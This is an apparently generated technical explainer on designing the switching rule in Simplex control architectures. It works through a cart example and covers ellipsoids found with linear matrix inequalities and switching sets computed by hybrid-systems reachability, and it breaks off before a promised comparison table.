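# Designing the switch in Simplex architectures: linear matrix inequalities and hybrid-systems reachability

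## What the switch in a Simplex architecture has to decide

A Simplex architecture runs a physical machine with control software that nobody has been able to prove safe. It pairs that software with a simpler, verified controller and puts a switch between the two. The unproved controller normally runs the machine. The switch hands control to the simpler one when the machine nears a state from which that controller could no longer bring it back to safety. Engineers have used this design, or close relatives of it, in aircraft, robots and road vehicles. Most of the difficulty is in designing the rule for when to switch.

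The original purpose of Simplex, as described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), was to let factories and defence systems upgrade their software without stopping. In one of the paper's examples, a research department improved a production process on a pilot plant, but the line manager kept the improvement out of the real plant because the last attempt to modify the control code had taken the process down completely. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority. Under that scheme, new software on a minority of the computers has no effect, and new software on the majority brings the system down if it has a bug. Simplex drops the requirement that the redundant programs agree. Two controllers may send quite different commands as long as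 both meet the same safety requirements. A backup can therefore perform worse than the controller it replaces, much as an oxygen mask is a poor replacement for a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

### Three components in a loop

A Simplex architecture has three components. The *complex controller* is high-performance but unverified, while the *safety controller* is simpler and verified. Papers also call the first "advanced" or "high-performance" and the second "baseline" or "high-assurance". The *decision module* reads the machine's state at regular intervals and uses a rule called the *switching logic* to choose which controller acts.

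In each pass of the loop, sensors measure the machine, both controllers compute a command, and the decision module forwards one of the two commands to the motors or brakes. The machine moves, and the sensors measure again. The time between two decisions is the *decision period*, written δ. Nothing can replace the chosen controller until this period ends.

A Simplex architecture resembles a driving lesson. The student drives and may make mistakes that no one can list beforehand. The instructor has a second brake pedal and uses it when the student is about to cause an accident. To do this, the instructor needs to know how quickly the car can stop, but doesn't need to predict the student's mistakes.

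Like a brake pedal, the safety controller doesn't have to get the system to its destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry between the two controllers as fundamental to Simplex: they need not offer equivalent functions, and the safety controller only has to maintain or recover safety. Engineers can therefore keep the safety controller simple enough to verify.

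Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes the Boeing 777, where the gap between the two controllers is smaller. The normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and the secondary one uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha says that the 777, under its normal controller, should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise.

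The complex controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or a piece of software, because it depends only on where the aircraft is heading and whether a pull-up can still keep it from hitting the ground.

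The decision module has to decide whether a command would take the machine to a state that the safety controller can stabilise. If it would, the command is safe to execute, even if it is incorrect. The module checks the resulting state because it may be impossible to tell whether a given steering command, for example, is correct. Some other software produces output that can be checked directly. In Sha's example, a fast, unverified program sorts a list, a single pass checks that the output is in order, and a slow, verified program sorts the list again if it isn't.

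### States that are lost before anything has gone wrong

The *state* of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with the commands it receives, determines what it does next. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and speed. The *dynamics* are the equations that describe how the state changes under a given command. A controller uses *feedback* when it computes each command from the measured state, so each command affects the state used to compute the next one.

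Safety requirements are constraints on the state, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. The states that violate any of these constraints form the *unsafe set*.

For any machine with inertia, the switch must take over from the complex controller before the state reaches the unsafe set, because a violation can become unavoidable while the state is still outside it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken any constraint, but no driver or controller can prevent the crash. In their subtler example, an aircraft must stay at least 30 metres from its formation leader. It may be slightly further away than that and still be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

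The set that matters is therefore a smaller one, the *recoverable region*, which consists of the states from which the safety controller avoids the unsafe set forever. This region depends on the safety controller, so weaker brakes shrink it even if the wall stays in the same place.

A set is *invariant* under a given controller if the system never leaves it once inside. The recoverable region is invariant under the safety controller, because if that controller keeps the machine out of the unsafe set forever from some state, it also does so from every later state on the same path. To prove that a machine stays safe for all time, it is enough to find a set that contains the machine's current state and no unsafe states, and show that the state never leaves it under the safety controller.

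### A cart on a track

A cart on a straight track illustrates these sets. Its position x is measured in metres from the middle of the track, and its velocity v in metres per second, positive to the right. The constraints are |x| ≤ 10 m, because the track ends there, and |v| ≤ 10 m/s. Position changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate the motor commands, which is at most 5 m/s² in either direction.

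Each state is a point (x, v) in a square with sides of 20 units and an area of 400. Everything outside the square is unsafe. The safety controller brakes at the full 5 m/s² until the cart stops, then holds it there.

Suppose the cart moves right at speed v. Full braking stops it after v/5 seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels (v/5) × (v/2) = v²/10 metres before it stops. It stays on the track exactly when

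x + v²/10 ≤ 10 (for v above 0).

For a cart moving left, the corresponding condition is x − v²/10 ≥ −10. A cart at rest is recoverable anywhere on the track. The speed limit adds no further condition, because braking only lowers the speed.

All four states below satisfy both constraints, and one of them is already lost.

| Position x (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Stops at (m) | Recoverable |
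|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 4.9 | 9.9 | yes |
| 5 | 9 | 8.1 | 13.1 | no |
| −5 | 9 | 8.1 | 3.1 | yes |
| 9 | −9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | yes |

The cart in the second row is in the middle of the right half of the track and within its speed limit. Even if it brakes at once, it runs off the end about 0.7 seconds later, still moving at 5.6 m/s. The cart in the last row is only a metre from the end but safe, because it is moving away from it.

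At each speed v between 0 and 10, the condition removes a strip of width v²/10 from the right-hand edge of the square. Integrating v²/10 from 0 to 10 gives a removed area of 1000/30, or about 33.3. The mirrored corner at the lower left has the same area, so the recoverable region has an area of 400 − 66.7, or about 333. If the safety controller brakes only half as hard, the braking distance doubles to v²/5, both corners double in area, and the region shrinks to about 267.

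No safety controller could achieve more than the 333 reached with full braking, because no other command stops the cart in a shorter distance. The corners are therefore lost under any controller. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same parabola for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle, with a maximum acceleration of 1 instead of 5. They give the general name for the largest such region, the *viability kernel*.

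The decision module must also account for the decision period, because a recoverable state can become unrecoverable before the next decision. Suppose a cart at x = 7 m is moving right at 5 m/s. It can stop at 9.5 m, so its state is recoverable. The decision period is 0.1 s, and the module leaves the complex controller in charge for one more period, during which that controller pushes right at full power. At the next decision, the cart is at 7.525 m and moving at 5.5 m/s. It now needs 3.025 m to stop, which takes it to 10.55 m, past the end of the track. The state has become unrecoverable, although no constraint was broken at either decision.

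So the decision module has to switch while the state is still inside the recoverable region, and early enough that nothing the complex controller does in one decision period can take the state out of it. The states in which the module must switch form the *switching set*. For the cart, that set includes a band along the inside of each parabola, which is wider at higher speeds and for longer decision periods.

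All of this assumes that the equations are accurate. If the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the parabola is in the wrong place, and a guarantee derived from it does not hold near the edge.

### Safe, and not too cautious

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) sets two requirements for the switch. It should guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state, and it should use the complex controller as much as possible. The first is easy to meet alone, by always running the safety controller, which stops the cart and keeps it stopped. The cart then never breaks a constraint, but it is useless. The same group wrote "Safe design is easy!" on a slide in a 2014 talk, *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*. Failing the second requirement is called *conservatism*, which means switching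 in states where the complex controller could safely have continued.

A switching rule's conservatism can be measured by how much of the recoverable region it excludes. Suppose the switch lets the complex controller run only while |x| ≤ 5 and |v| ≤ 7. Every state in that box is recoverable, because a cart starting from the worst corner stops at 9.9 m. But the box has an area of 140, about 42 per cent of the recoverable region, before any allowance for the decision period. The switch would unnecessarily disengage the complex controller even if the cart were standing still at x = 8.

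The two kinds of error are not equally bad. If the engineer's estimate of the recoverable region is too large, the machine can crash. If it is too small, the switch merely acts too early, and the machine spends more of its time under the worse controller, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out. Designers therefore approximate the region from the inside and then try to get as much of it back as they can. (When to return control to the complex controller is a further question, with its own risks.)

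The 2014 slides describe what would, in principle, be the best switching logic. It predicts the next state from the current command, then checks whether the safety controller can recover from that state. For the cart, the check is one line of arithmetic, but most machines have no such formula. One could cover the state space with a grid and simulate the safety controller from every grid point, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 11 variables and 100 values for each, there are 10²² points, and at a microsecond per simulation the job would take 317 million years. To finish within an hour, the grid could have only about 7 values per variable, which for an angle means one value every 51 degrees. However fine the grid, the simulations would not prove that the safety controller can recover from the states between the points.

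### Why this suits neural networks

The usual way to certify control software is to test or prove its behaviour before anyone uses it. Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, called exhaustive testing impossible for software that adapts or has close to infinitely many states, and neural networks have made the problem more pressing. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, write that a network can fail when it meets situations unlike its training data, when an attacker makes imperceptibly small changes to its input, or when the graphics processor delivers its answer late. They treat the network as untrustworthy by definition. Simplex allows this because the safety argument depends on the safety controller and the decision module, not on the inner workings of the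 complex controller. As Hobbs and colleagues note, the proof gets no harder when the complex controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. For a network that is retrained often, not having to repeat the proof may matter more. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller. A bad enough network would trigger the switch constantly, so the machine would stay safe but get little work done.

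Two main methods are used to find a large part of the recoverable region for machines more complex than the cart. The first finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region by solving linear matrix inequalities, which are conditions on matrices that standard optimisation software handles well. The second, hybrid-systems reachability, computes with whole sets of states at once to find the states from which the machine could end up in the unsafe set.

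## Switching at an ellipsoid found with linear matrix inequalities (1995–2001)

The group that invented Simplex developed the ellipsoid method a few years later. Sha and colleagues worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense. Their 1995 design specified how to replace control software on a running machine, but not how to calculate the states in which the new software must give up control.

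### Changing the software while the machine runs

The 1995 design upgrades a program in stages. The system runs the new program alongside the old one, feeding it live sensor data and monitoring its output without using it. Once that output has settled, the system switches from the old program's output to the new one's. Without this wait, the new program might jolt the machine because it would take over with no record of its recent motion. If several programs must change at once and one change fails, the system goes back to the old set.

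Since a bug may appear only hours later, each subsystem can also include a *safety unit*, which runs the safety controller. The new program communicates with the rest of the system only through this unit, so the unit can cut it off. A faulty program could still use up the processor's time. One remedy in the design is to give the safety unit a higher priority than the programs it guards.

The group demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep balanced upright. They invited audience members to edit the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the edits could improve the control but not degrade it. This was a good test of the mechanism, but it covered only the bugs the audience thought of.

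A safety proof requires an exact boundary. The 1995 paper sorted states into operational states, "mishap" states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. It defined the safety margin as the shortest distance from the operational states to the mishap states. But this distance doesn't account for the cart's speed, which affects whether it can still stop.

*The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) addressed the control-theory side of the problem, using the example of plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, an industrial process for laying down thin films. In 1999 Danbing Seto and Lui Sha published two reports, one on an engineering method for developing safety regions and one on the inverted pendulum. Bak and colleagues cite the pendulum study as the source of the ellipsoid method. In 2000 Seto, Enrique Ferreira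 and Theodore Marz published a case study that used linear matrix inequalities to develop the baseline controller for landing an F-16 automatically.

By 2001, upgrades were no longer the only reason for the Simplex design. That year Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Crenshaw (2008) reads as presenting a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

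### A quantity that can only fall

The method starts from a linear model of the machine,

z′ = Az + Bu.

Here z is the state, z′ is its rate of change, u is the command, and A and B are constant matrices. (Most papers write x for the state, but in the cart example x is the position.) For the cart, z = (x, v). A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B is the column (0, 1), so the two lines of the equation are x′ = v and v′ = u. The origin, z = 0, is the safe operating point, where the cart is at rest in the middle of the track.

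The safety controller is also linear. It commands u = Kz, where K is a row of numbers called *gains*. If K = (−0.5, −0.5), the cart's controller commands u = −0.5x − 0.5v. The first term pulls the cart towards the middle, and the second resists its motion. Substituting u = Kz into the model gives z′ = (A + BK)z, which describes the machine under its safety controller.

A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it can never climb higher than the point where someone let it go. A *Lyapunov function* generalises this energy. It is a function of the state that is positive everywhere except at the origin and decreases along every trajectory under a given controller. The ellipsoid method uses the simplest kind,

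V(z) = zᵀPz,

where P is a symmetric matrix. For the cart this is an expression of the form ax² + bxv + cv². P has to be *positive definite*, meaning that zᵀPz is above zero for every z other than the origin. The states with V ≤ 1 then form an ellipsoid around the origin, or an ellipse when there are two state variables.

Differentiating V along a trajectory gives

V′ = zᵀ[P(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀP]z.

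If the matrix in square brackets is negative definite, V falls at every state except the origin. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid, where V ≤ 1, then cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above 1. The ellipsoid is therefore invariant under the safety controller. If it also contains no unsafe states, every state in it is recoverable.

This argument covers infinitely many trajectories by testing a single matrix. It needs no simulation and leaves no gaps between grid points.

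### Making the problem convex

Many ellipsoids pass this test, and the designer wants the largest. The designer also wants to choose K, since a better safety controller has a larger recoverable region. But the condition on V′ contains the product PBK, in which both P and K are unknown. Such problems can have many local optima, and a solver may stop at a bad one.

A change of variables removes the product. Let Q = P⁻¹, and multiply the bracketed matrix by Q on the left and on the right. This keeps it negative definite, because zᵀQMQz is just the expression for M evaluated at the point Qz. The result is

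(A + BK)Q + Q(A + BK)ᵀ ≺ 0,

where "≺ 0" means negative definite. K now appears only in the product KQ. Calling that product Y gives

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0.

The condition is now linear in both unknowns, Q and Y, so it is called a *linear matrix inequality*, or LMI. The average of any two solutions is also a solution, so the solutions form a convex set. Standard software can search such a set for its best point without getting stuck at a local optimum. Once the software has found Q and Y, the gains are K = YQ⁻¹.

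The safety limits come next. Each can be written as aᵀz ≤ 1 for some fixed vector a. The track limit x ≤ 10, for example, has a = (1/10, 0). The largest value that aᵀz takes anywhere in the ellipsoid is √(aᵀQa), so the whole ellipsoid respects the limit exactly when

aᵀQa ≤ 1.

In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) credit this test to one of Seto and Sha's 1999 reports. The test is linear in Q. For the cart's track, it requires the upper-left entry of Q to be at most 100, which covers both ends of the track because the ellipse is symmetric.

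The method also requires that the safety controller never command more than the motor's limit, u_max, anywhere in the ellipsoid. By the same reasoning, KQKᵀ ≤ u_max², or equivalently YQ⁻¹Yᵀ ≤ u_max². The inverse makes this constraint nonlinear, but the Schur complement, a standard result on block matrices, turns it into an equivalent LMI, which requires the matrix with block rows (u_max², Y) and (Yᵀ, Q) to have no negative eigenvalues.

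The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of det Q. Maximising log det Q gives the same ellipsoid as maximising the volume and keeps the problem convex. The designer supplies A, B and the limits, and the solver returns a controller and the region in which that controller is safe.

Nobody has to trust the solver, because checking its answer takes only a few matrix calculations. The switching rule also takes little computation. For a pendulum on a cart, which has four state variables, computing zᵀPz takes about twenty multiplications per decision.

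### The cart's ellipses

Take the gains above, u = −0.5x − 0.5v, and the ellipse

7x² + 8xv + 10v² ≤ 540.

Write W for the left-hand side, so that V = W/540. Since x′ = v and v′ = u, W changes at the rate

W′ = 14xv + 8v² + (8x + 20v)u.

Substituting the controller for u cancels the xv terms and leaves W′ = −4x² − 2v². This is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the ellipse is invariant.

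In the solver's terms, Q has rows (100, −40) and (−40, 70), and Y = (−30, −15). The left-hand side of the LMI is then the matrix with rows (−80, 40) and (40, −30). This matrix is negative definite, as required, because its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant, 2400 − 1600 = 800, is positive.

The square roots of the diagonal entries of Q give the largest position and speed in the ellipse. The position reaches √100 = 10 m, exactly the end of the track, and the speed reaches √70, about 8.4 m/s. The largest command is √22.5, about 4.7 m/s², which the motor can deliver, so the ellipse meets every limit. Its area is π√5400, about 231, which is 69 per cent of the exact recoverable region's area of 333.

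The area depends on both the gains and the matrix P:

| Safety controller | Ellipse | Largest speed (m/s) | Largest command (m/s²) | Area | Share of recoverable region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x − 0.5v | 7x² + 8xv + 10v² ≤ 540 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 231 | 69% |
| −0.5x − 0.5v | 23x² + 23xv + 25v² ≤ 1771 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 264 | 79% |
| −0.5x − v | 2x² + 2xv + 2v² ≤ 50 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 91 | 27% |
| −0.5x − v | x² + 2xv + 2v² ≤ 50 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 157 | 47% |

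The second controller resists speed twice as strongly as the first, but its ellipses are smaller. When the cart passes the middle of the track at 6 m/s, the second controller commands 6 m/s², more than the motor can deliver, while the first commands only 3 m/s². The best ellipse for the second controller's gains, shown in the fourth row, covers less than half of the recoverable region. If the solver also chooses the gains, it can find an ellipse with an area of about 275, and no linear controller that stays within the motor's limit has a larger invariant ellipse.

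A smaller ellipse is sometimes the better choice. The first two rows of the table have the same controller, so the cart moves identically in both, but the proof for the larger ellipse has almost no slack. If the motor delivers 1 per cent less than the controller commands, the left-hand side rises at some states on the edge of that ellipse, and the guarantee no longer holds. The ellipse of area 231 is still invariant when the motor delivers 15 per cent less, so the examples below use it.

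A designer can build in slack by adding a term αQ to the left-hand side of the LMI, which forces V to fall at a rate of at least αV. This also limits how long a recovery takes, which the basic inequality does not. In the ellipse of area 231, V falls at a rate of at least 18 per cent of its current value per second, so it shrinks to a tenth within about 13 seconds. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing design methods for backup controllers for ignoring the deadline by which a dangerous trajectory must be corrected.

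### Switching before the edge

The ellipse is invariant only under the safety controller, and the complex controller can push the state out of it within one decision period. In *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan summarise Seto and colleagues' rule as letting the complex controller act while the state is "(well) within" the ellipsoid. For the cart, one can calculate how far inside the state must be.

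Suppose the decision period is 0.1 s and the complex controller may command any acceleration up to 5 m/s² in either direction. On the edge of the ellipse, r = √W equals √540, or about 23.24. Under the worst command, r grows at a rate of at most 0.476r + 15.8. The first term comes from the cart's own motion and the second from the motor. A state with W = 420 starts at r = 20.49 and can reach at most 23.11 in one period, which is just inside the edge.

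So the decision module lets the complex controller run while

7x² + 8xv + 10v² ≤ 420

and switches otherwise. The safety controller then always takes over inside the larger ellipse, where the proof holds. The smaller ellipse has an area of about 180, or 54 per cent of the recoverable region. With a longer decision period it would have to be smaller still.

### Machines that are not linear

Unlike the cart, most machines are not exactly linear. Wang and colleagues linearise a pendulum on a cart by replacing the sine of its angle with the angle itself. To keep the error small, they restrict the angle to within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of upright, where the replacement is off by at most 1.5 per cent. This restriction adds another limit on the state to the LMIs and shrinks the ellipsoid, although the real pendulum may be recoverable at 20 degrees. A proof about the linear model also doesn't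 cover the remaining error, however small.

One answer keeps the LMIs and puts bounds on the error. Within 0.3 radians, the sine of an angle always lies between 0.98 times the angle and the angle itself. Engineers call a term that stays between two straight lines in this way *sector-bounded*, and a technique known as the S-procedure turns a condition on every function in the sector into a matrix condition. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) uses it to derive LMIs for a harder problem, in which an attacker may be falsifying sensor readings or motor commands. The secondary controller uses only sensors that the designer assumes to be out of the attacker's reach. (Sum-of-squares methods go further and replace the quadratic V with a polynomial of higher degree.)

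Ferreira and Krogh, working at the same university in the same years, took a more radical approach and learned the region from experiments, without using the equations. In *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Network Estimates of Stability Regions*, they trained two neural networks for each available controller. The first estimates whether the controller can bring the machine to its target from the current state, and the second estimates how well it would do so, measured as a total cost. At each decision, the switching rule picks the controller with the lowest estimated cost among those whose estimated region contains the state. To prevent endless switching back and forth, the rule normally returns to a controller only after its estimated cost has dropped below the lowest value reached when that controller was last in use.

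To get training data, the designer defines an inner region from which the controller is certain to succeed and an outer region that counts as failure. Each experiment starts from a state between the two and runs until the machine reaches one of them. The network learns to predict which region the machine will reach from a given state. To keep the estimate cautious, Ferreira and Krogh accept a state only if the network's output exceeds a threshold and does not change steeply nearby. After training, they set the threshold high enough that the network classifies all the training and validation data correctly.

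Ferreira and Krogh tested the rule on a vessel in a water tank that rises and sinks as a piston changes the size of the air bubble inside it. One controller worked well near the target depth, while the other worked over a wider range but oscillated unacceptably near the target. They trained the networks on a model first and then adapted the cost estimates with data from twenty runs on the real tank. When they moved the target from 13 to 25 inches, the rule first selected the wide-range controller and switched to the other after about 5.5 seconds.

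That is a sensible choice, but it is weak evidence of safety, since both controllers were sound and the rule only had to choose the better one. Ferreira and Krogh report that their estimated regions were much less conservative than those of most other methods. They also prove a stability theorem, which assumes that every estimated region lies inside the true one. Training does not establish this assumption because, like grid simulation, it proves nothing about the states between the tested ones. An ellipsoid found with the LMIs leaves out many recoverable states but includes no unrecoverable ones if the model is right.

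### Full power, awkward shapes and unlikely commands

Even with a perfect linear model, the ellipsoid leaves out states from which the safety controller could recover. If the cart is at x = 5 m and moving right at 6 m/s, full braking stops it at 8.6 m, well short of the end of the track. But 7x² + 8xv + 10v² is 775 at the initial state, far above 540, so the decision module would have switched long before the cart reached it.

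Part of the reason is the ban on *saturation*, which occurs when a controller commands more than the motor can deliver. At this state the linear controller commands −5.5 m/s², and the LMIs admit only ellipses in which the command never exceeds 5 m/s² in magnitude. Yet saturation is harmless here. The motor delivers its full 5 m/s² until the command drops below that, and the cart is inside the ellipse by the time it turns round at about 8.6 m. The 2014 slides by Bak and colleagues list this pessimism as the method's first drawback. The restriction is odd for a safety controller, because full braking is most useful in an emergency. A later design by the same group lets the machine leave the ellipsoid when a calculation during operation shows that it will return safely.

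The other part is the shape, since a recoverable region need not be an ellipsoid, and the misfit gets worse as the number of state variables grows. The slides compare a ball with the box that just encloses it. In two dimensions the ball fills 79 per cent of the box. In four, the number of variables for the pendulum on a cart, it fills 31 per cent, and in ten it fills a quarter of one per cent. These figures don't estimate what the method loses on any given machine, because real recoverable regions are not boxes either. But simple limits on each variable, such as a maximum speed and a maximum angle, do form a box, and any ellipsoid inside a ten-dimensional box leaves almost all of it uncovered.

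Several ellipsoids together can cover more states than a single one. Wang and colleagues design several safety controllers, each with different gains and its own ellipsoid, and let the complex controller run anywhere in the union. When the state is about to leave the union, the decision module finds an ellipsoid that contains it and starts the matching controller. This needs no new theory, because each controller is safe in its own ellipsoid, and Wang and colleagues note that it also works for the original Simplex. However, engineers have to verify every extra controller. Fici and Ducard (2026), in *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis*, instead start with one invariant set certified by a Lyapunov function and enlarge it by adding *predecessors*, the states that lead into it. For a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, the enlarged set is much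 less conservative than the original.

The margin for the decision period also causes unnecessary switches because the designer has to fix it in advance for every command the complex controller might give. Suppose the cart is at x = 3 m and v = 5 m/s, where 7x² + 8xv + 10v² is 433. This is above 420, so the module switches. If the complex controller was about to push right at full power, the value would have reached 545 by the next decision, so the switch was needed to keep the cart in the larger ellipse. If it was about to brake at full power, the value would have dropped to 412 and the switch was unnecessary. The decision module has access to the actual command, but a rule that tests only the state doesn't use it. This affects a competent complex controller most, because it usually brakes when it should. Testing the command as well requires predicting the next state during operation, which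 takes computing time that the fixed ellipsoid doesn't need.

### When the machine itself changes

All the replies so far assume that the machine still obeys the equations it had on the day of the design. A damaged wheel or wing changes those equations, and the old ellipsoid may then no longer be invariant. RSimplex, short for Robust Simplex, is Wang and colleagues' extension of the architecture to such failures. They add an unknown term f to the model,

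z′ = Az + Bu + f(z, t),

and assume known bounds on how large f can be and how fast it can vary with the state, before and after any failure.

Their safety controller estimates f and subtracts a correction for it from the usual command Kz. If the correction works well enough, the real state stays within some distance ε of the path that the undamaged linear model would follow from the same starting point. The designer computes the invariant ellipsoid for the linear model as before, then shrinks it so that every point of the smaller ellipsoid is at least ε from the edge of the larger one. A machine inside the smaller ellipsoid at the switch may drift out of it afterwards, but it never leaves the larger one.

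Two conditions can trigger the switch. The first is that the state is on the edge of the smaller ellipsoid and moving outwards. The second is that the machine's motion differs from the linear model by more than it would if the machine were in working order, which an *uncertainty monitor* checks. The monitor's estimate doesn't depend on whether the complex controller's commands are sensible, so it detects physical failures but not software faults.

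Wang and colleagues tested both triggers in simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion. They ran the monitor 5,000 times with different starting states and failure times, and it detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of the runs. It missed a disturbance that oscillated faster than its filter could follow. The state then drifts to the edge of the ellipsoid, where the first trigger, the ellipsoid rule, switches controllers, though the aircraft takes much longer to settle. In another simulation, the complex controller began sending random elevator commands at 0.25 seconds. The ellipsoid rule switched at 0.56 seconds, and the safety controller then steadied the aircraft through two physical failures, at 1 and 2 seconds.

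These are simulations of a model with two state variables. The theory excludes sensor and actuator failures, which is a large exclusion for an aircraft because a jammed elevator is an actuator failure. It also assumes that the limits on the state stay the same after the damage, though a weakened wing might need stricter ones. Even under these assumptions, covering worse failures with a given controller requires a larger ε, which shrinks the smaller ellipsoid and eventually leaves it empty.

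## Switching sets computed by hybrid-systems reachability (2009–2013)

The ellipsoid method requires one linear equation that describes the machine everywhere in the ellipsoid. No such equation exists for a car that changes gear or a motor that reaches its limit. From 2009, Stanley Bak, Sayan Mitra, Marco Caccamo and others at the University of Illinois developed a method that doesn't require one. They started from the unsafe set and worked backwards through the machine's equations to find the states that can lead to it.

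### Machines with several sets of equations

In 2000, Asarin, Bournez and colleagues studied a related problem in *Effective Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Systems*. Their examples of machines that follow different equations at different times include a car with gears and a liquid container with valves. They point out that an engineer can compute a stabilising controller for a single linear equation directly from the matrices A and B. This doesn't work when the system switches between equations, and sometimes the only option is to search the state space by brute force, as computer scientists do when they verify programs.

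The usual model for such a machine is a *hybrid automaton*. It has a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equation. Each mode also has a staying condition, which lists the states in which the mode may remain active, and each pair of modes has a switching condition, which lists the states in which the machine may pass from one to the other. (Many papers call the staying condition an "invariant", which is a different thing from an invariant set.)

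The cart has three modes under its safety controller. While it moves right, x′ = v and v′ = −5, and the mode can stay active as long as v ≥ 0. The mode for leftward motion mirrors this, with v′ = +5. When v reaches 0, both modes lead to a third, in which the cart stands still.

A hybrid automaton can model saturation in the same way. The linear controller from the ellipsoid example, u = −0.5x − 0.5v, commands more than the motor's maximum of 5 m/s² whenever x + v is above 10 or below −10, and the motor then runs at full power in the commanded direction. So this controller also has three modes: full power left, full power right, and the linear rule in between. The method based on linear matrix inequalities had to keep the cart out of the two full-power modes, but a hybrid automaton can include them.

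Clark and colleagues give an example in which an ellipsoid would be of little use. Two aircraft must stay at least 5 miles apart. If we plot the position of one aircraft relative to the other, the unsafe set is a disc with a 5-mile radius, surrounded by safe states. An ellipse that avoids the disc can cover safe states on only one side of it. In the model, one aircraft holds its course while the other avoids it using four modes: cruise, turn left, fly straight and turn right.

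For each mode, one can compute the relative positions that lead to a conflict. If both aircraft keep their heading and speed, these positions are the disc and a strip ten miles wide that stretches back from it along the line of approach. A turn changes the relative velocity and so rotates the strip. A left turn prevents the conflict from positions that are unsafe in cruise but safe in the left-turn mode. If a position is unsafe for cruising, turning left and turning right, none of the three manoeuvres prevents the conflict, so a switch has to act before the aircraft reach such a position.

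### Two steps back from the unsafe set

Write BackReach(S, C) for the states from which the machine can enter a set S while controller C is running, together with S itself. This is the *backward reachable set* of S under C. With the subscript ≤δ, it includes only the states from which the machine can enter S within δ seconds. The switching set is then

G = BackReach≤δ(BackReach(U, SC), CC′),

where U is the unsafe set, SC is the safety controller and CC′ is a stand-in for the complex controller.

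The inner set, BackReach(U, SC), contains the states from which the safety controller cannot keep the system safe. The states outside it form the recoverable region. The outer step finds the states from which the complex controller could drive the system into the inner set before the next decision.

This is enough to keep the machine out of the unsafe set, provided that it starts outside G. If the state is outside G at a decision, the module leaves the complex controller in charge, and by the definition of G the state stays recoverable throughout the next period, including at the next decision. If the state is still outside G then, the same argument applies. If it is now in G, the safety controller takes over in a recoverable state and keeps the machine safe from there.

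The inner step has no time limit because the safety controller may have to run forever. The outer step needs a limit because a complex controller that pushed right for long enough could run the cart off the track from any state, so without one G would cover the cart's entire square.

CC′ may issue any command that the actuators accept, and may change it at any moment. This covers everything the real complex controller could do, so the designer doesn't need a model of it. Asarin and colleagues had used the same technique, called non-determinism, to describe a machine's behaviour under all potential controllers. However, their problem assumes that the engineer has equations for every mode and uses an algorithm to work out where to switch between them, whereas one of the modes in a Simplex architecture is a program that nobody has modelled, often a neural network in later work.

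Like the ellipse's fixed margin, this is needlessly strict on a competent controller. A designer can make G less strict by limiting the complex controller's commands. If a verified filter held the cart's complex controller to 2 m/s² in either direction, G would be smaller, but the cart would accelerate more slowly.

### The cart's switching set

The first step for the cart is already done. The safety controller cannot save a cart moving right if x + v²/10 is above 10, and the mirrored condition applies to a cart moving left.

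For the second step, let the decision period be 0.1 s. The worst command for a cart moving right is +5 m/s² throughout, because it makes both the position and the speed at the next decision as large as possible. The position becomes x + 0.1v + 0.025 and the speed becomes v + 0.5. Putting these into the braking formula shows that the complex controller may continue if

x + v²/10 + 0.2v + 0.05 ≤ 10.

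The speed must also be at most 9.5 m/s, or the cart could break its speed limit within the period.

At x = 5 m and v = 6 m/s, the left-hand side is 9.85. Even after the worst possible period, the cart could stop 15 centimetres before the end of the track, so the complex controller may continue. At the same position and 7 m/s, the left-hand side is 11.35. Full braking would still stop the cart at 9.9 m, but the decision module has to switch now because the next decision may come too late.

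The table compares this rule with the one from the ellipsoid method, which lets the complex controller run while 7x² + 8xv + 10v² ≤ 420.

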